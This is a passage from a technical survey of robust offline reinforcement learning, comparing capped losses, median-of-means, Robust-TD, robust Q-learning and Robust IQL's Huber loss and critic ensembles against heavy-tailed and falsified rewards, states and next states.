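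On the chain, the capped method scored 45.9 when the added noise was twice the average value, and between 48.5 and 50.4 when it was four to ten times the average. The smallest outliers lowered the score most, perhaps because some of them fell below the cap.

A simpler defence is to clean the log before running the ordinary method. With 5% outliers, a general-purpose outlier filter raised the ordinary method's score on HeartSteps from 1383 to 1442, well below the capped method's 1579. On the chain, the filter raised the score from 41.1 to 44.5, while the capped method scored 49.5. The capped method likely does better partly because it compares each reward with the prediction for its own state and action, so it can catch a step count that is normal overall but very odd for a tired participant on a rainy day.

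One capped variant, which adds a constraint that keeps both actions reasonably likely in most states, did score worse on the clean HeartSteps log, with 1550 against 1574 for the same method without the cap. Oddly, its score rose as the experimenters added outliers, reaching 1571 at 9%. The 2017 paper reports no loss on clean data for a method with the same constraint, but its figures are nearly identical to those the 2018 paper gives for the unconstrained method. It is therefore unclear whether the cap lowers the constrained method's score on clean data.

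### Where the capped loss breaks down

The first fit includes the false records, and every later step depends on that fit. This is less dangerous when the critic estimates a single average. If all the sound rewards are equal, all the false ones are equal, and the false ones are in the minority, the first fit always lies closer to the sound rewards. In a regression, however, one record with an extreme state can pull the fit so close to itself that the record looks sound.

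Suppose the critic has a single feature $x$ and predicts $wx$. Ten accurate records have $x = 1$ and a reward of 1, so the right weight is 1. One false record has $x = 20$ and a reward of −20. The first fit gives $w = -0.95$, with a squared error of 3.8 for each accurate record and 0.95 for the false one. If the method discards records with a squared error above 2, it removes all ten accurate records, and refitting to the false one gives $w = -1$. If the cap is 4, it keeps all eleven records and $w$ stays at −0.95.

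The capped loss at $w = -1$ is 20 (ten records at the cap of 2), while at the correct weight it is only 2. The method misses this better solution because the problem is not convex. It has several local minima, and alternating between weights and refits leads to a nearby one. Zhu and colleagues prove that, if $T$ stays fixed, no round increases the capped loss and the procedure stops after finitely many rounds, but they do not prove that it stops at the best solution.

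A badly chosen fixed cap can discard every record. Suppose the 98 sound rewards are 10 and the two false ones are −150. The first fit is then 6.8, and with $T = 4$ every record's error exceeds the cap. With no records left, the ridge penalty sets the prediction to 0, which is still too far from both 10 and −150 for any record to be included again. The boxplot rule normally prevents this, because a cap above the third quartile keeps at least three quarters of the records.

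The method is also a contextual bandit, so its critic predicts only the immediate reward and leaves out delayed effects, whether or not the data contain outliers. According to the HeartSteps simulator's equations, a message sent in an average state adds about 125 steps immediately. But it also tires the user, which reduces the step count by 150 at the next decision point and by about 500 in total before the effect fades.

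The 2017 paper leaves it to future work to apply the cap to a critic whose targets include next-state values. It calls this "much more challenging" because estimating a value function is not an ordinary regression. The targets change whenever the critic does, so the proof that each round lowers the same loss no longer applies. The cap can also keep the critic from learning at all. Suppose a maze gives a reward of 100 at the exit and nothing elsewhere, and the critic starts at zero everywhere. The record that reaches the exit has a squared error of 10,000, and all the others have no error. With any cap below 10,000, the critic discards that record and its estimates stay at zero.

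### Extreme rewards that are real

Cayci and Eryilmaz avoid this deadlock by letting the threshold grow. Their algorithm is temporal-difference learning with a linear critic, $V(s) = \phi(s)^\top\theta$, where $\phi(s)$ is the list of features of state $s$. For the $t$-th record it computes the usual update,

$$g_t = \big(r_t + \gamma V(s_t') - V(s_t)\big)\,\phi(s_t),$$

and applies it only if its length is at most a radius $b_t$. Otherwise it skips the record. (The paper calls this clipping, although the algorithm doesn't shorten the long updates.) One of the schedules is simply $b_t = t$. In the maze, a record of the exit would begin to count after about 100 updates.

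The analysis assumes that the rewards are correct but heavy-tailed. It requires a finite average of $|r|^{1+p}$ for some $p$ between 0 and 1, where $p = 1$ means finite variance. For the Pareto noise with tail index 1.4 that ruined ordinary temporal-difference learning in their experiments, $p$ can be anything below 0.4. If $u$ bounds the average of $\|g_t\|^{1+p}$, then skipping updates longer than $b$ has two effects:

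- It introduces a bias of at most about $u\,b^{-p}$, because the skipped updates contained real information.
- It limits the average squared length of the remaining updates to $u\,b^{1-p}$, even if the original updates had infinite variance.

As $b$ grows, the bias shrinks towards zero. The second quantity grows, but slowly enough for averaging over many updates to control it. After $n$ updates, the mean squared error of the value estimate is at most of order

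$$n^{-p/(1+p)}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n^{-p}\ \text{ if no feature is redundant,}$$

with an extra logarithmic factor in the second case when $p = 1$. For $p$ near 0.4, cutting the mean squared error to a tenth takes about 3,200 times as many records at the first rate and about 320 times as many at the second. With finite variance it takes 100 and roughly 10 times as many. Besides heavy tails, the theorems assume that the true value function is exactly linear in the features and that the average reward in each state lies between −1 and 1. If the value function isn't linear, a fixed approximation error remains.

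They then add an actor. Natural actor-critic rescales the policy gradient so that the size of a step reflects how much the policy itself changes. If the policy and the critic use the same features, the update is very simple: average the critic's weights over its training run, multiply by a step size, and add the result to the policy's weights. The algorithm alternates between $n$ critic updates and one such step, for $K$ rounds. With high probability, the best of the $K$ policies then falls short of the optimum by at most about

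$$\frac{1}{\sqrt K} + n^{-p/(2(1+p))} .$$

For a shortfall of $\eta$, this requires about $\eta^{-4-2/p}$ samples in total. Halving the shortfall takes 64 times as many samples when the variance is finite, and about 512 times as many at $p = 0.4$. The guarantee also requires every policy along the way to visit the states and actions of an optimal policy often enough, which is a form of coverage.

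This is the only actor-critic guarantee among the methods in this section that handle next-state values. It doesn't apply to a fixed log because the critic needs fresh data from the current policy in each round. Cayci and Eryilmaz leave learning from another policy's data to future work, and their experiments test only the critic.

A growing radius suits extreme rewards that are real, since all of them should eventually count, but it only delays the damage from false ones. Suppose the 100 example rewards arrive repeatedly in random order. A critic that starts at zero with $b_t = t$ skips the rewards of −50 for about the first 50 updates. It then uses all of them, and its estimate drifts back to −0.02.

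Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also assume that the extreme rewards are real, but they work from a fixed log. They estimate averages with the median-of-means, which splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. If the 100 example rewards are split into ten blocks of ten, at most two blocks contain a false reward. At least eight blocks therefore average exactly 1, so the median is 1.

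The blocks can't be too small. With one reward per block, the method returns the median, which is the wrong quantity when rewards are skewed. Before centring, the Pareto noise with tail index 1.4 has a mean of 3.5 and a median of about 1.6.

For heavy-tailed data, the error of median-of-means shrinks as $n^{-p/(1+p)}$, the same rate as for a plain average, but large errors are rarer. For an error bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$, the plain average's bound includes a factor of $\delta^{-1/(1+p)}$, compared with $(\log(1/\delta))^{p/(1+p)}$ for median-of-means. With finite variance and a failure probability of one in 10,000, these factors are 100 and about 3.

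ROAM, the method for evaluating a given policy, splits the log by trajectories, trains a separate critic on each part, and takes the median of their estimates as the value of an action in a state. ROOM does the same with estimates of the best achievable $Q$ and derives a policy from the result. The spread among the critics' estimates also indicates how uncertain each value is, and ROOM can use it to make the values pessimistic. With heavy-tailed rewards, the paper reports errors 1.5 to 30 times smaller than those of non-robust evaluation methods, and scores 1.3 to 3 times higher than those of the undefended learners on several D4RL tasks.

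Neither method has a guarantee against false records, and splitting a whole log into a few parts gives little protection against them. If 1,000 of 100,000 records are false and the log is split at random into five parts, each part contains about 200 false records. The median of five critics trained on these parts is no better than any one of them. Median-of-means works against contamination only if most blocks are clean, which requires many small blocks.

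### False rewards

Maity and Mitra choose the blocks with this in mind. Their algorithm, Robust-TD, is a defence against their own attack on linear critics. It relies on the fact that the reward enters the temporal-difference update in only one place, the product $\phi(s_t)\,r_t$. For each new record, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds the new product to the history of all earlier ones, keeping a separate series for each feature.
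2. It takes only every $m$-th entry of each series. Successive states resemble each other, and spacing the entries out makes them nearly independent.
3. It computes the median-of-means of each series and uses these medians in place of the current product.
4. If the resulting vector is longer than a threshold, it uses zero instead.

A single false reward therefore never enters an update directly. The number of blocks is at least twelve times the expected number of false entries, so on average at most one block in twelve contains a false entry. At a contamination fraction of 1%, blocks have about eight entries or fewer.

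The threshold in step 4 shrinks over time, whereas Cayci and Eryilmaz's radius grows. Robust-TD applies its threshold to an average of many records. That average should become steadily more accurate, so a large deviation becomes more suspicious. The threshold is only a safeguard for the rare cases in which the median-of-means fails, and it is rarely exceeded if set correctly.

After $n$ steps, the mean squared error of the critic's weights is at most

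$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right) + O(\varepsilon),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The first term matches ordinary temporal-difference learning on clean data. The second never goes away, but it doesn't depend on how large the false rewards are. It does grow with the variance of the true rewards, with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, and when some states are rarely visited.

Could a cleverer method remove the second term? The answer is no, and a small example shows why. Let $\sigma$ be the largest standard deviation the true rewards may have, and consider two worlds:

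- In world A, every true reward is 0. With probability ε, the adversary replaces it with $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.
- In world B, the true reward is $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The adversary draws its replacements from the same distribution, so it changes nothing.

The logs from the two worlds have the same distribution, but the average reward is 0 in A and $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in B. Any estimate of the average reward from these logs is therefore wrong by at least $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}/2$ in one of the two worlds. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, the extreme rewards are 10 and the averages differ by 0.1. If the averages differ by this amount at every step and γ = 0.99, the values differ by 10.

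Maity and Mitra prove more generally that, for any estimator, there is a problem in which its error is at least of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}/(1-\gamma)$ with probability at least one half. Squaring this lower bound gives the same dependence on ε, σ and γ as the upper bound for Robust-TD, which differs only by including the factor for rarely visited states.

Robust-TD allows heavy-tailed true rewards alongside the false ones, but their variance must be finite, which excludes the Pareto noise above. It also needs ε, bounds on the mean and variance of the rewards, and an estimate of how quickly the starting state stops affecting the process. In practice, users would have to guess these inputs. The method evaluates one fixed policy and has no actor.

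### From evaluating a policy to finding one

Q-learning is the standard way to learn the best policy without a separate actor. It fits $Q$ to the target $r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ and picks the action with the highest estimate. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) gives near-optimal guarantees for the synchronous version, in which the learner samples every state–action pair at every step. This is possible in a simulator, but a log contains only one pair per step.

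Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, study the case where each step updates only one state-action pair. Their algorithm keeps all the rewards seen so far for each pair and estimates their mean with a version of the trimmed mean. It uses half the rewards to set a low and a high cut-off, moves any reward in the other half that lies outside the cut-offs to the nearer one, and averages that half. The algorithm then uses a shrinking threshold to reject estimates that are still implausible. The largest error in any $Q$ value is at most of order $1/\sqrt n + \sqrt\varepsilon$, and they prove that no method can avoid an error of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

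Another version doesn't require known bounds on the size or variability of the true rewards. It replaces these bounds with a slowly growing function of time and achieves nearly the same rate.

A gap remained between the guarantee and the lower bound. In the guarantee, the damage from false rewards grew as the least-visited pair became rarer, and in the lower bound it did not. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, closed the gap in July 2026, and their algorithm, BR-Async-Q, also tolerates false next states. It divides the data into batches and leaves $Q$ unchanged within each batch. At the end of a batch it makes one update for every state–action pair:

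1. Take the trimmed mean of the pair's rewards in the batch, and clip it to a fixed range.
2. For each record of the pair, look up the best current $Q$ value at the logged next state, clip these values to a known range and average them.
3. Move $Q$ about halfway towards the first result plus γ times the second.

The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of records, so each batch is long and each update averages over many records. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest error in $Q$ after $n$ records is at most of order

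$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{5/2}\sqrt{\nu n}} \;+\; \max\!\left\{\frac{\varepsilon_{s}}{(1-\gamma)^2},\ \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{r}}}{1-\gamma}\right\},$$

leaving out logarithms and the scale of the rewards. Here $\nu$ is the share of records that belong to the rarest pair, $\varepsilon_r$ is the fraction of false rewards and $\varepsilon_s$ the fraction of false next states. The rarest pair now affects only the first term, which vanishes as data accumulate.

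In the error bound, the term for false next states grows with $\varepsilon_s$ rather than its square root, because a false next state can only point to another state, whose $Q$ value lies within a known range, while a false reward can be any number. But the next-state term also divides by a higher power of $1-\gamma$, which can make it larger than the reward term. With 1% of each kind of error and $\gamma = 0.99$, the next-state term is 100 and the reward term is 10, ignoring constants. These are upper bounds with unknown constants, and only the reward term has a matching lower bound, but the difference is consistent with the experiments in which false next states did the most damage to IQL.

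Three assumptions limit this guarantee. It applies only to the tabular setting, where the algorithm stores a separate value for every state–action pair. It treats the states in the data as independent draws, although Maity and Mitra expect the analysis to extend to a single trajectory. The trimmed mean requires a contamination fraction below about 8%, far less than the 30% in the usual D4RL test.

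The adversary is also weaker than in some other models, because it chooses what to write into the corrupted records but those records are selected at random. An adversary that could select the records itself could target a single rare state-action pair. If a pair has 100 records in a log of 10,000, corrupting 1% of the log is enough to replace all of them, and no average of those records would help. The known limits for offline policy learning assume this stronger adversary.

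In simulations on a grid world with 100 states, the experimenters replaced between 0.1% and 1% of the rewards with −1,000,000 and the same share of next states with random ones. Averaged over 100 runs, the estimates from ordinary Q-learning ended far from the true values, while those from BR-Async-Q stayed close. BR-Async-Q also remained robust with 20% of the records corrupted, a much larger share than the theorem covers.

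The batches were much shorter than the theory requires. The paper lists 40 actions, which gives 4,000 state–action pairs, and the theorem would then need batches of well over a million steps. The test of batch length used batches of 1,000 to 10,000 steps. The method evidently works under looser conditions than those in the proof, at least for this attack. But a reward of −1,000,000 is about the easiest kind of outlier to remove in a task with average rewards of at most 10.

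The two asynchronous Q-learning methods also need several records of the same state and action, which is a harder problem for robots. States and actions in the Hopper log are continuous, so hardly any pair occurs twice and there are almost no repeated rewards to trim. Robust-TD avoids this problem by averaging products of features and rewards over all states, but it needs fixed features, and a neural network's features change throughout training. The Huber loss needs neither repeated pairs nor fixed features, because it limits the influence of each record separately.

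## The Huber loss and critic ensembles

The capped loss drops a record once its error is too large. The Huber loss keeps every record but limits how hard any one of them can pull. Sun, Zhou and Fan (2017), in *Adaptive Huber Regression*, give the standard definition. For an error $e$ and a threshold $\delta$, the loss and its derivative are

$$\ell_\delta(e)=\begin{cases} e^2/2 & \text{if } |e|\le\delta,\\ \delta|e|-\delta^2/2 & \text{if } |e|>\delta,\end{cases} \qquad\quad \ell_\delta'(e)=\max\{-\delta,\ \min\{e,\ \delta\}\}.$$

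The derivative of the Huber loss with respect to the error is the error, clipped to $[-\delta, \delta]$. A record's influence on the fit therefore grows in proportion to its error up to the threshold $\delta$, as in least squares, and stays constant beyond it.

In the earlier example, 98 of the 100 rewards equal 1 and the other two are false rewards of −50. With $\delta = 1$, the Huber loss limits the pull of each false reward on the estimate $q$ to 1, so together they pull it down by 2, while the 98 sound rewards pull it up by $98(1-q)$. These balance at $q = 1 - 2/98$, or about 0.98, so the actor keeps the better action. The estimate would be the same if the false rewards were −5,000,000.

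The capped loss gave exactly 1 here because it removed the effect of the false rewards entirely. The Huber loss never removes their effect completely, but it avoids two failures of the capped loss. It is convex when the critic is linear, so a bad first fit can't trap the procedure in a poor local minimum. It also works in the maze whose only reward is 100 at the exit. The exit record's gradient with respect to the estimate has a constant size of $\delta$ until the estimate comes within $\delta$ of the target, so the critic learns about the exit, though slowly.

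In the example, the estimate depends on $\delta$ and equals $1 - 2\delta/98$ for $\delta$ up to about 50. It is 0.998 at $\delta = 0.1$ and 0.796 at $\delta = 10$, which is just low enough for the actor to switch to the action worth 0.8. Above 50, every error falls in the squared part of the loss, and the estimate is the least-squares value of −0.02.

A small threshold biases the estimate when the true rewards are skewed. The action that earns 1 nine times out of ten and 11 the tenth time is worth 2 on average. The Huber estimate is 1.11 with $\delta = 1$ and 1.56 with $\delta = 5$, and it reaches 2 only when $\delta$ is at least 9. As $\delta$ shrinks, the estimate approaches the median. A critic with $\delta = 1$ would therefore rank this action below one that always earns 1.5, the same error that the capped loss produced. The classical rule sets $\delta$ at 1.345 standard deviations of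 the noise, which loses only about 5% in efficiency when the noise is normal. Sun and colleagues note that any fixed threshold leaves a bias when the noise is asymmetric.

### Robust IQL

Yang and colleagues added the Huber loss to IQL, along with two other changes, and called the result Robust IQL.

The method first normalises each dimension of the states by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, both computed over all states and next states together. The same posture can appear as the next state of one record and the state of another, and pooling gives it the same coordinates in both places, so $V$ gives it the same value. Normalisation raised IQL's scores in most of the corrupted settings, although earlier work had found that it hardly matters on clean logs.

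The mean and standard deviation are not robust themselves. In a log of 100,000 records, a single value 1,000 standard deviations from the mean more than doubles the pooled standard deviation, so normalization squeezes the sound values in that dimension together. The noise in the D4RL tests is too mild to cause this.

Robust IQL then trains $K$ critics, usually three or five, instead of IQL's two. Each critic fits the same target, $r + \gamma V(s')$, with the Huber loss. The paper divides the loss by $\delta$, which doesn't move its minimum.

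IQL would take the smallest of the $K$ estimates, but Robust IQL takes a low quantile $Q_\alpha$. It sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and takes the value at position $\alpha(K-1)+1$, interpolating if that position is not a whole number. With five critics, $\alpha = 0.25$ gives the second-lowest estimate and $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the median. With two critics and $\alpha = 0$, the rule reduces to IQL's minimum.

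The quantile acts as a penalty on disagreement. If the critics' estimates scatter independently and normally around a common mean with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $Q_\alpha$ lies below that mean by the following multiples of $\sigma$:

| $\alpha$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

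The penalty grows with more critics or a lower quantile. With five critics, it is larger than IQL's at $\alpha = 0.1$ and slightly smaller at $\alpha = 0.25$.

The last step replaces $Q$ with $Q_\alpha$ in IQL's other two losses, the one that fits $V$ and the weighted imitation loss.

Disagreement therefore lowers $V$ and reduces how much the policy copies the record. With five critics, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 3$, a disagreement of $\sigma = 1$ lowers $Q_\alpha$ by 0.90. For a given $V$, this cuts the record's imitation weight to about 7% of what the mean estimate would give it, while a disagreement of $\sigma = 0.1$ cuts it to 76%.

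However, $V$ is fitted to the same lowered values. If $V$ fits a false record closely, $Q_\alpha - V$ is near zero and the record keeps a weight of about 1. The penalty works only to the extent that $V$ fits the sound records nearby instead of the false one.

The critics all learn nearly the same value where the log contains many similar sound records. They disagree more about a record with a false state or action because the log contains few others like it, so each network's estimate depends more on its random starting weights. Yang and colleagues found that the penalty was larger on the corrupted part of a log than on the sound part.

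This explanation is less convincing for false rewards and next states. These change only the target, and all the critics are trained on the same false target for an ordinary state and action, so they could easily agree on a wrong value. The penalty also affects some accurate records, because the critics will tend to disagree about a rare but excellent action in the log too, and the policy will then copy it less.

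### Scores against IQL

In the standard test with 30% corruption, Robust IQL averaged 60.0 under random corruption, against 43.6 for IQL. Under adversarial corruption it averaged 56.2 against 33.1. The table breaks these figures down by element, averaged over the three robots:

| Corrupted element | IQL, random | Robust IQL, random | IQL, adversarial | Robust IQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
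| States | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Actions | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Rewards | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next states | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |

False next states account for about 60% of the improvement under random corruption. On Hopper, the score rose from 1.3 to 51.5 with random next states and from 1.3 to 65.7 with adversarial ones, though the latter had a spread of 21.1 across the four training runs.

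For both of those Hopper results, Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which takes the median of the ensemble. The median doesn't systematically lower the value estimates, so pessimism can't explain the recovery. Dropping the minimum, which had driven IQL's values down in this setting, probably helped, along with the Huber loss and normalisation.

Part of Robust IQL's lead may have little to do with corruption. Its score fell 17.0% from its clean-data level under random corruption and 22.0% under adversarial corruption, while IQL's fell 31.2% and 46.0%. If those percentages refer to the overall averages, Robust IQL scored about 72 on clean logs and IQL a little over 60, so Robust IQL would already lead by roughly ten points without corruption.

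Removing the Huber loss hurt performance most when components were removed one at a time on Hopper and Walker2d, with 20% of the records corrupted for each of the four elements at once. In further tests with only one element corrupted at a time, normalisation helped against all four kinds of corruption. The Huber loss was more useful against false rewards and next states, and the quantile was more useful against false states and actions. This would make sense if the Huber loss limits the damage from bad targets and the critics disagree mainly about unusual inputs.

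Robust IQL still performs poorly when states are false. On HalfCheetah with random false states, it scored 27.3, below the 33.4 of plain copying. When Xu and Chen trained it on the same task with their optimiser for flat minima, it scored about 34, only level with copying. On Walker2d, a sequence model called Decision Transformer scored 54.5, compared with 28.4 for Robust IQL. Decision Transformer predicts actions from a stretch of the trajectory, so it doesn't have to rely on a single state that may be false.

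A better critic also helps little when the policy copies badly falsified actions. Adversarial actions at twice the usual scale cut Robust IQL's score to 7.9 on Walker2d and 23.8 on Hopper, compared with 3.0 and 21.8 for IQL.

In AntMaze, a harder set of tasks, a simulated four-legged robot earns a reward only for reaching a goal in a maze. With 20% corruption, and milder noise in the states, Robust IQL averaged 34.5 and IQL 19.4. Robust IQL's clearest gain was with false rewards, where it scored 61.0 on one maze and IQL scored 12.4. With false actions it did no better than IQL, averaging 47.8 against 49.0.

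These gains require little extra computation. Running 1,000 training steps on Hopper took 9.2 seconds, compared with 8.7 for IQL and 14.1 for EDAC.

The comparison favours Robust IQL in one respect. The experimenters searched over 24 combinations of $K$, $\alpha$ and $\delta$ and used different settings for different robots and corrupted elements, while IQL kept the same $\beta$ and $\tau$ throughout. Someone with a real log usually doesn't know which element is corrupted, so the settings for the mixed case are more useful guidance than the individually tuned values. In that case, $K = 5$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1$ were the best choices or close to it.

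The paper's tuned values of $\delta$ aren't safe to use as thresholds without checking the code, because its formula and appendix disagree about what $\delta$ does. Under the formula, a small $\delta$ makes the loss resemble absolute error. The appendix instead describes $\delta = 0.1$ as closest to squared error and $\delta = 3$ as closest to absolute error. The appendix's version fits the other results better, because $\delta = 0.1$ worked best against false states and actions, where the Huber loss mattered least.

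### What the convergence proof covers

Yang and colleagues back the Huber loss with a convergence lemma. It holds $V$ fixed and assumes that every target in the log equals its correct expected value, $r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, plus noise. The noise must average zero, and its absolute value raised to the power $1+p$ must have a finite average for some $p > 0$. (The paper writes $\nu$ for $p$.) With a suitable $\delta$, the fitted critic $\hat Q$ then satisfies

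$$\sup_{s,a}\Big|\hat Q(s,a) - r(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\Big| \;\lesssim\; N^{-\min\{p/(1+p),\,1/2\}},$$

where $N$ is the number of records and the sign $\lesssim$ leaves out constants. When the variance is infinite, this is the rate that median-of-means achieves.

The assumptions fit heavy-tailed noise but not tampering, because an adversary has no reason to make its errors average to zero. In the 100-reward example, the errors average −1.02.

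The choice of $\delta$ makes the problem worse. The lemma relies on a theorem by Sun and colleagues, which requires $\delta$ to grow with the amount of data, as $\sqrt N$ when the variance is finite and faster when it isn't. This growth removes the bias from skewed noise, which is at most of order $\delta^{-p}$. But like Cayci and Eryilmaz's growing radius, it only delays the damage from false rewards. In the example, the full damage returns once $\delta$ passes 50, whereas with $\delta$ fixed at 1, the estimate stays at 0.98 however long the log gets.

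So the lemma does not cover the fixed threshold that protects against false rewards. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limit, distinguishing their kind of robustness, which concerns the tails of the data, from the older kind for an $\varepsilon$ share of contaminated records. *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2023) extends adaptive Huber regression to learners that collect their own data, again for heavy-tailed noise.

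A fixed threshold does offer a simpler kind of protection. If the sound targets for an action all agree and a share $\varepsilon$ of the targets, less than half, is false, the false targets can move the estimate by at most $\delta\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, even if they all err in the same direction. For $\delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, that is 0.43. Adversarial next states do tend to cause errors in one direction, because the attack searches for the state with the lowest value, and Robust IQL still averaged 54.0 against them. This bound explains that result better than the lemma does. The guarantee is weak, though, because an error of 0.43 at every step can add up to 43 in the values when $\gamma = 0.99$.

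Both arguments also require multiple records of the same state–action pair. The lemma's proof gives each pair its own parameter, and with that parameterization, Sun and colleagues' theorem requires the number of records to exceed a constant times the square of the number of pairs. For the grid world with 4,000 pairs, this threshold is 16 million times the constant. In the Hopper log, hardly any pair occurs twice.

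A neural network critic shares its weights across all state-action pairs, so sound records nearby can outweigh a false one. But a network flexible enough to match every target would fit the false ones too, bringing the Huber loss to zero. The critics in these tests have two hidden layers of 256 units, or about 70,000 weights for Hopper. That is fewer than the number of records, so they can't match every target separately, though they may still match some of the false ones.

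Some estimators have guarantees against contamination, such as the trimmed mean that Maity and Mitra use in their Q-learning method. They also note that when the true values are known to lie in some range, the ends of that range can serve as the cut-offs, which makes the error depend less on the share of false records. If the true values of the 100 rewards are known to lie between 0 and 2, this turns each −50 into 0 and the average is 0.98, the same as the Huber estimate with $\delta = 1$.

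### The Huber loss on clean data

The Huber loss was common in reinforcement learning long before anyone used it on corrupted logs. Programs based on DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that learned to play Atari games, usually train with it, though the evidence that it helps is mixed.

Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, trained DQN with the Huber loss and with squared error on four classic control problems and on MinAtar, a set of five miniature Atari games. DQN did much better with squared error on all of them, and in some cases it beat Rainbow, an agent that combines DQN with six later improvements.

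The result depends on the optimiser, the rule that uses gradients to update the network's weights. Those experiments used Adam, but the Huber loss tended to do better with RMSProp, which the original DQN used. On 60 full-size Atari games, Adam with squared error did far better than RMSProp with the Huber loss. Researchers also usually clip the rewards in Atari experiments, which leaves fewer outliers for a robust loss to handle. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021), however, reports no gain from squared error on Atari.

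Robust IQL also trains with Adam, so the MinAtar result suggests that replacing squared error with the Huber loss may hurt performance on a log with few false records. That result doesn't contradict the ablation on corrupted logs, where the outliers were real errors and far more numerous.

Some large errors carry the most important information in the data. *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping* (2022) describes a robot that earns a large reward for clearing a whole scene and much smaller rewards along the way. The paper suggests that squared error suits this task better than the Huber loss, because training should be sensitive to the rare large reward. This is only a suspicion, but it matches the skewed-reward example, in which a low threshold undervalued the better action.

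Patterson, Liao and White (2022), in *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions*, give a contrasting example. A program walks along the edge of a cliff and receives a huge penalty if it steps off. To act well, it only has to learn that stepping off is worse than walking on. Squared error makes the critic use much of its limited capacity to estimate the exact size of the penalty, so its estimates for other states may be less accurate.

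They tested this idea on small problems with a linear critic. In one problem, two states shared the same features, so the critic could not value both correctly, and the squared-error solution was about twenty times worse than the Huber solution. On two ordinary random walks, squared error was slightly better. They also trained neural networks with their loss and report that these networks clearly outperformed standard methods that clip the errors of individual records.

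Their loss differs from the one in Robust IQL, however. Robust IQL applies the Huber function to the error of each record and then averages. Patterson and colleagues average the errors at each state first and apply the Huber function to the result:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\delta(e)\,\big|\,s\big] \quad\text{compared with}\quad \ell_\delta\big(\mathbb{E}[e\,|\,s]\big).$$

Averaging first keeps one badly fitted state from distorting the others, but it does not protect against false records within a state. In the 100-reward example, the two false rewards enter the average before the Huber function limits them, so the estimate is −0.02, the same as with least squares.

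Applying the function to each record gives 0.98, but it has a theoretical drawback. In DQN the targets move as the critic learns, and Patterson and colleagues point out that the resulting updates don't minimise any known loss. It is not known where these updates end up. Robust IQL's targets also move, because $V$ changes throughout training, but the convergence lemma assumes $V$ is fixed and so doesn't cover this case.

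## Keeping the policy close to the logged behaviour

Robust losses and ensembles limit how far false records can distort the critic. One can also accept that the critic will sometimes be wrong and limit how far the actor may follow it. Offline methods already do this on clean logs, where the critic's guesses about unlogged actions are the main danger. The usual measure of the distance between the new policy $\pi$ and the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

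$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)} .$$

It is zero when the two policies agree, and infinite if $\pi$ ever takes an action that $\pi_b$ never takes.

### From the constraint to weighted imitation

Hu (2025), in *CAWR*, groups IQL with several older methods that share one starting point. They maximise the average advantage $A$ while keeping the divergence below a limit $d$:

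$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A(s,a)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)(s)\big]\le d .$$

The standard way to solve this is to put a price $\lambda$ on the divergence. For each state, one then maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[A(s,a) - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)}\Big],$$

with the probabilities summing to 1. At the maximum, the bracket has the same value for every action. Solving for $\pi$ gives

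$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_b(a|s)\,\exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\lambda\big),$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A tight limit means a large $\lambda$, which brings the exponential close to 1 and the policy close to the behaviour policy. A loose limit means a small $\lambda$, and the policy then nearly always picks the best logged action.

The learner doesn't know $\pi_b$, but the log is a sample of its actions. One can therefore fit a parametrised policy $\pi_\theta$ by minimising the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$. Apart from a constant, this equals $-\sum_a \pi^*(a|s)\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$, and substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ turns the sum into an average over logged actions:

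$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\lambda\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big].$$

This is IQL's weighted imitation loss with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. (The methods leave out $Z(s)$, which changes how much each state counts but not the best policy within a state.)

### How far a false value can move the policy

In the running example, one action is worth 1 and another 0.8, both are equally common in the log, and two false rewards in 100 lower the critic's estimate for the better action to −0.02. The true average reward of the resulting policy depends on $\beta$:

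| $\beta$ | Sound critic | Critic misled by two false rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain copying) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.80 |

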